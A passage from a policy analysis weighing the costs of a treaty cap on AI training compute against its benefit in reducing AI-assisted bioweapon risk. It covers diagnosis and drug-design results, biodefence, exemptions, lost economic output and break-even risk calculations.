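Governments could respond by requiring the measures the surveyed experts assumed: closed weights for models that can help novices, safeguards on those models and mandatory DNA screening. These rules would burden society less than a cap, but nearly as many countries would have to take part, because one developer could defeat them by releasing one model. Inspectors also couldn't act until the model existed. A forbidden training run takes weeks or months, which gives inspectors time to stop it, but publishing or stealing a finished model may take hours.

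Mandatory DNA screening is worth adopting with or without a compute cap, because it lowers the risk from models already in circulation. Good safeguards on closed models probably provide most of the protection against novices that a cap would. The remaining case for a cap depends on whether governments can keep the weights of the next generation of models from being published or stolen.

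## What a cap below the current frontier would cost

The losses from a cap depend largely on what happens to existing models. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, people could keep using every model trained before it took effect, so society would give up only the improvements that larger training runs would have brought. A stricter treaty could also withdraw all existing models above the cap, which would take away benefits people already have.

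Withdrawing existing models works well only if they are closed, because a developer can switch those off. Copies of open-weight models would stay on people's computers, so attackers could keep models with no safeguards while law-abiding users lost the models with the best ones. Drafters of a weapons treaty would still be tempted to require withdrawal, because some existing models can already help with biological or chemical weapons.

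If existing models stay in use, better tools and more time per answer can still make them more useful, so a cap would forgo only part of the gains from future progress.

### Medical diagnosis

The best-measured benefit comes from a Microsoft study that *Science* published in October 2026. In Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, a language model plays a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests, question each other's assumptions and track costs. The system starts with a few sentences about a patient and has to request all other information. *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On emergency department cases, the scores were 80.3% for the system and 46.8% for the physicians.

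The cases were simulations, and the doctors were generalists working alone on problems they would normally refer to someone else. Microsoft's researchers expect a smaller gap against specialists. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also points out that none of the patients were healthy, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. Microsoft plans to test the system at a Boston hospital.

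Results for individual models help show how much of this benefit depends on frontier models. The figures below are all for the hard cases. Those for o3 come from Nori and colleagues, and the rest come from Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*.

| Model | Alone | With Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% |
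| o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% to 85.5% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | About 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87% |

OpenAI rated o3 below High and treated GPT-5 as High, yet the two scored almost the same on their own. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from different versions of the study, but it suggests that a cap just low enough to exclude the first High models would have sacrificed little diagnostic performance. Older models also do well. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a Harvard study, partly based on real emergency patients, in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often beat doctors. Yildirim identifies the model as o1-preview, which dates from 2024.

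However, a 2024 model can be far above a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI lists o1 among the models above 10^25 FLOP. If a treaty let existing models stay in use, hospitals would keep all of these systems, and progress would depend mostly on clinical trials and on who is liable for a wrong diagnosis. If the treaty withdrew every model above 10^24 FLOP, they would probably lose every OpenAI model in the table.

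Developers might be able to replace them with smaller models. Microsoft's system raised the accuracy of ordinary models by an average of 11 percentage points without extra training, and helped weak models most. But Sizov reports that the gap between weak and strong models was larger than the gain from the system, so diagnosis seems to need considerable general ability. Microsoft is also training a health model with the Mayo Clinic for release in 2027, which may show whether specialised training can make up for scale. If a developer matched o3's general ability under the cap, the new model might also match o3's ability to help with biology, and the cap would then be too high for its purpose.

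### Drug discovery and basic biology

The case for needing a frontier model is stronger in biology. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to do parts of drug design about ten times faster. The model chose where a drug should bind, ran specialised design software and recovered from failures without human help. It produced strong candidates for 9 of 14 protein targets. These are Anthropic's own results about its own product, and a strong candidate still needs much more development to become a medicine.

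Speeding up one stage tenfold has a smaller effect on the length of the whole programme. If, hypothetically, design took one year of a ten-year programme, doing it ten times faster would save about eleven months. The other nine years would still go to laboratory work, clinical trials and approval.

Much of the drug design work could continue under a cap, because most of the specialised software takes little compute to train and skilled people can operate it, as they did before. They would work more slowly, and fewer laboratories could afford them. If existing models stayed in use, Mythos 5 could keep doing this work, and the loss would be whatever its successors would have added.

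Anthropic's genomics result is similar. Working largely independently for just over a week, Mythos 5 assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and trained a small model to recognise cells that do the same job in different animals. The small model beat a recently published one that was 100 times larger. A cap would probably permit the small model, but under a withdrawal rule biologists would have to design it without Mythos 5.

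Two other results depend more directly on the frontier model. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of the company's weaker Opus models about 80% of the time. Mythos-class models also did better than specialised protein models, without being trained for the task, at predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapy. A small specialised model is therefore a poor substitute here, but Anthropic warns that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, which makes the benefit hard to separate from the risk.

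Few working biologists have these benefits, though, because Anthropic's safeguards already limit most of them to a weaker model. So a treaty that withdrew Mythos-class models would take less from biologists today than Anthropic's results imply. The bigger loss would be the wider access that better safeguards might have allowed later.

### Vaccines, surveillance and screening

People who work on biodefence (protection against natural and deliberate outbreaks) could also lose useful models, and the loss would be greater for some tasks than for others.

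Vaccine design is the task most likely to benefit from a frontier model. Designers already use small specialised models such as AlphaFold, and a model like Mythos 5 could run these tools faster during an outbreak. But manufacturers would still have to test and produce the vaccine. Vaccine work also overlaps with what the cap is meant to prevent. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that information for making a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*).

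Disease surveillance seems to depend less on model scale. It mainly involves spotting unusual genetic sequences or sudden rises in cases, which ordinary statistics and small models can do if laboratories collect enough samples. General-purpose models can help by reading reports in many languages, which existing ones already do well.

Ordinary software can screen DNA orders against a list of known pathogens. Recognising an AI-designed sequence by its function takes a model trained on proteins, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow nearly all such models. Developers of these screening models need data on dangerous viruses, so controls on pathogen data could hinder them more than a compute cap would.

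If existing models stay in use, a cap would affect biodefence mainly by somewhat slowing the design of vaccines and treatments. None of these judgements rests on a direct comparison, but researchers could make one by giving two biodefence teams the same exercise, one with the best current model and the other with the best one the cap would allow.

### Exemptions for specialised models

Exemptions could reduce these losses. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body exempt activities that its director considers safe, including medical technology and self-driving cars. An exempt developer could train above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP normally need written approval, but the body could instead presume that approval will follow. The United States and China could each veto an exemption.

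Few biological tools would need permission to exceed the cap, since Halstead found only three above even 10^23 FLOP. The burden for most developers of these tools would be the approval process, which also restricts them to a list of permitted training methods. A presumption of approval would remove much of this burden, but would be risky for tools that could help someone redesign a virus. A weapons treaty could presume approval for models that read X-rays or drive cars, and require a full review of any model trained on data about dangerous pathogens.

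Exemptions above the cap are harder to justify. Good diagnosis seems to depend on broad ability, so a large medical model would probably be a large general model with detailed knowledge of infectious disease. The treaty body could require its developer to remove the most hazardous biology from the training data, keep the parameters secret and show that the model can't help novices even after fine-tuning. A model that met these conditions would be fairly safe, but only a few well-funded organisations could build one.

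### The value of further progress

Scher and colleagues list forgone benefits, as well as costs to industry and financial markets, among the downsides of their plan. The size of these losses is largely guesswork, because economists' forecasts of how much AI will add to growth differ by a factor of about ten. Most of the forecasts also include gains from people learning to use existing models. If those models stay in use, the cost of a cap is only the gains that need larger training runs.

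The table shows how the range matters, assuming that the world economy produces about $120 trillion a year and that a cap prevents some extra growth each year. The figures don't include compounding.

| Growth prevented each year | Lost output in year 1 | Lost output in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $0.12 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| 0.4 percentage points | $0.48 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
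| 1 percentage point | $1.2 trillion | $6 trillion |

The losses from a cap start fairly small and grow every year, because the world falls further behind where it would have been without the cap. The average yearly loss is therefore much smaller for a short cap than for a long one.

Withdrawing existing models would add a cost from the first day. If a billion people would each want $20 a month to make up for switching to a permitted model, the loss would be $240 billion a year. That figure is also invented, and it leaves out businesses. Anthropic quotes the payments company Stripe as saying that Fable 5 finished a change to a 50-million-line program in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. One customer's example can't support an estimate for the whole economy, but it illustrates how much of the loss would fall on work unrelated to biology.

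### Chips and data centres

A cap would also make some investment in computing less valuable. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, which would cost about $620 billion to replace at the mid-2025 price of $31,000 each. Newer chips do more computation per dollar, so the chips may cost less than that to replace, but buildings and power supplies would add to the total. The stock of chips has grown quickly since then.

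Most of these chips would stay in use if existing models remained available, because the same chips can answer users' questions. Kumar and Manning assign 40% of computing power to training released models. If that share had no other use, about $250 billion of chips would sit idle, but almost none would if demand for answers were high enough to use it all. The loss could be greater if the rule also withdrew existing models above the cap, since smaller models need less computation per answer, though people might use them more.

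Scher and colleagues would let companies keep owning their data centres but move many smaller groups of chips into monitored sites. They note that the US government can take private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. Compensation would shift the loss from shareholders to taxpayers without making it smaller.

Adding stranded investment to the value of lost progress would count part of the cost twice. A chip is valuable because of the work it can do, and the estimate of lost output already includes that work. The investment figure is more useful for predicting who will oppose a cap than for deciding whether the cap is worthwhile.

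### How much risk a cap has to remove

A break-even test asks how far a cap must lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe to pay for itself:

required cut in yearly probability = yearly cost of the cap ÷ loss from one catastrophe

If a cap costs $500 billion a year and an attack would cause a loss of $16 trillion, the cap breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by about 3.1 percentage points. The cost is about 0.4% of world output. The loss is roughly the value of COVID-19's 7 to 13 million excess deaths at $1.5 million each. The next table shows the result for other costs and losses.

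| Loss from one catastrophe | Cap costs $50 billion a year | $500 billion | $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion (about 1.3 million deaths) | 2.5 points | 25 points | 100 points |
| $16 trillion (about COVID-19's death toll) | 0.3 points | 3.1 points | 12.5 points |
| $160 trillion (ten times as many deaths) | 0.03 points | 0.3 points | 1.25 points |

The break-even point depends heavily on the value placed on a life. American regulators often value each prevented death at more than $10 million. At $10 million, COVID-19's deaths alone would come to between $70 trillion and $130 trillion, and a cap costing $500 billion a year would break even if it cut the annual probability of a pandemic that deadly by only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

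The test should count only the risk that remains after cheaper measures. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts estimated (at the median) that if AI let half of non-experts make influenza, the yearly risk of a major epidemic would rise by 0.95 percentage points. With strict safeguards and mandatory DNA screening, they estimated a rise of 0.1 points. If such an epidemic caused a loss of $16 trillion, a cap that removed the entire 0.95 points would be worth $152 billion a year, while a cap that removed only the last 0.1 would be worth $16 billion.

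On those figures, a cap costing $500 billion a year fails the test with or without other safeguards. If the loss were $100 trillion, the cap would be worth $950 billion without the other safeguards and $100 billion with them, so it would pass only if governments failed to adopt them. A cap might cost much less than $500 billion in its first year, which would make it easier to justify as a temporary measure while governments put safeguards in place.

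These values could be too low, because the experts assumed that every frontier model would have closed weights, which no major economy requires, and because the question did not cover models that help design novel pathogens. They could also be too high. The survey counted any epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, so the typical loss might be far smaller than COVID-19's, and a cap can't remove the risk from models people have already downloaded.

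A temporary cap may also postpone some risk instead of removing it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses while the computing power available to it keeps growing. The pause adds time at a dangerous stage of AI development, but the laboratory then moves through later stages faster than it otherwise would have. If nobody learns anything useful during the pause, these effects cancel out for a pause that starts in month 12.8 of the modelled period, and a later pause raises total risk. According to the paper, catching up faster could itself be dangerous if risk rises more than in proportion to speed. The model concerns AI development in general, so its dates don't carry over to weapons. For a weapons cap, much of the benefit would depend on whether governments used the time to improve screening and stock up on vaccines and protective equipment.

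### Extreme losses and better defences

Supporters of a cap can reply that averages matter less than the worst outcomes. In the bottom row of the table, a cap costing $500 billion a year breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.3 points, and for an even worse disaster the reduction needed would be tiny. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to make a similar argument about superintelligence. It finds that a shared moratorium can serve each state's own interests once the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the expected benefit of being ahead. The same reasoning applies to a contagious pathogen, because it could spread to the country that released it.

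The economic argument for a cap to prevent biological attacks does not apply to chemical weapons. At $10 million per death, a chemical attack that killed 1,000 people would cause $10 billion in losses, so a cap costing $500 billion a year would have to prevent 50 such attacks a year to break even.

For biological weapons, the argument depends on how likely the worst outcomes are. Someone who wanted to cause ten times as many deaths as COVID-19 would probably need a pathogen worse than any known one, and most novices couldn't create one. This supports a cap based on CB-2 more than one based on novice uplift, and a CB-2 cap would be looser and have smaller downsides.

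Critics reply that defence also depends on progress, since better models could speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Scher and colleagues doubt that defenders can keep up. They suggest that biological weapons may be a case where attack takes few resources and defence is infeasibly hard, and add that attackers may have an early advantage even where defence eventually wins. A cap that leaves existing models in use gives defenders some time to build vaccine factories and pass screening laws, which takes years but doesn't require stronger models than those available now.

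But a cap would also slow the development of medicines against natural pandemics, which the break-even test leaves out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a natural pandemic as costly as COVID-19 has a 2% chance of starting each year, and that the models the cap forbids would have reduced its damage by a tenth. If such a pandemic caused $16 trillion in losses, giving up that protection would cost an average of $32 billion a year. This is twice the value of the risk that the cap would remove if strict safeguards and DNA screening were already in place.
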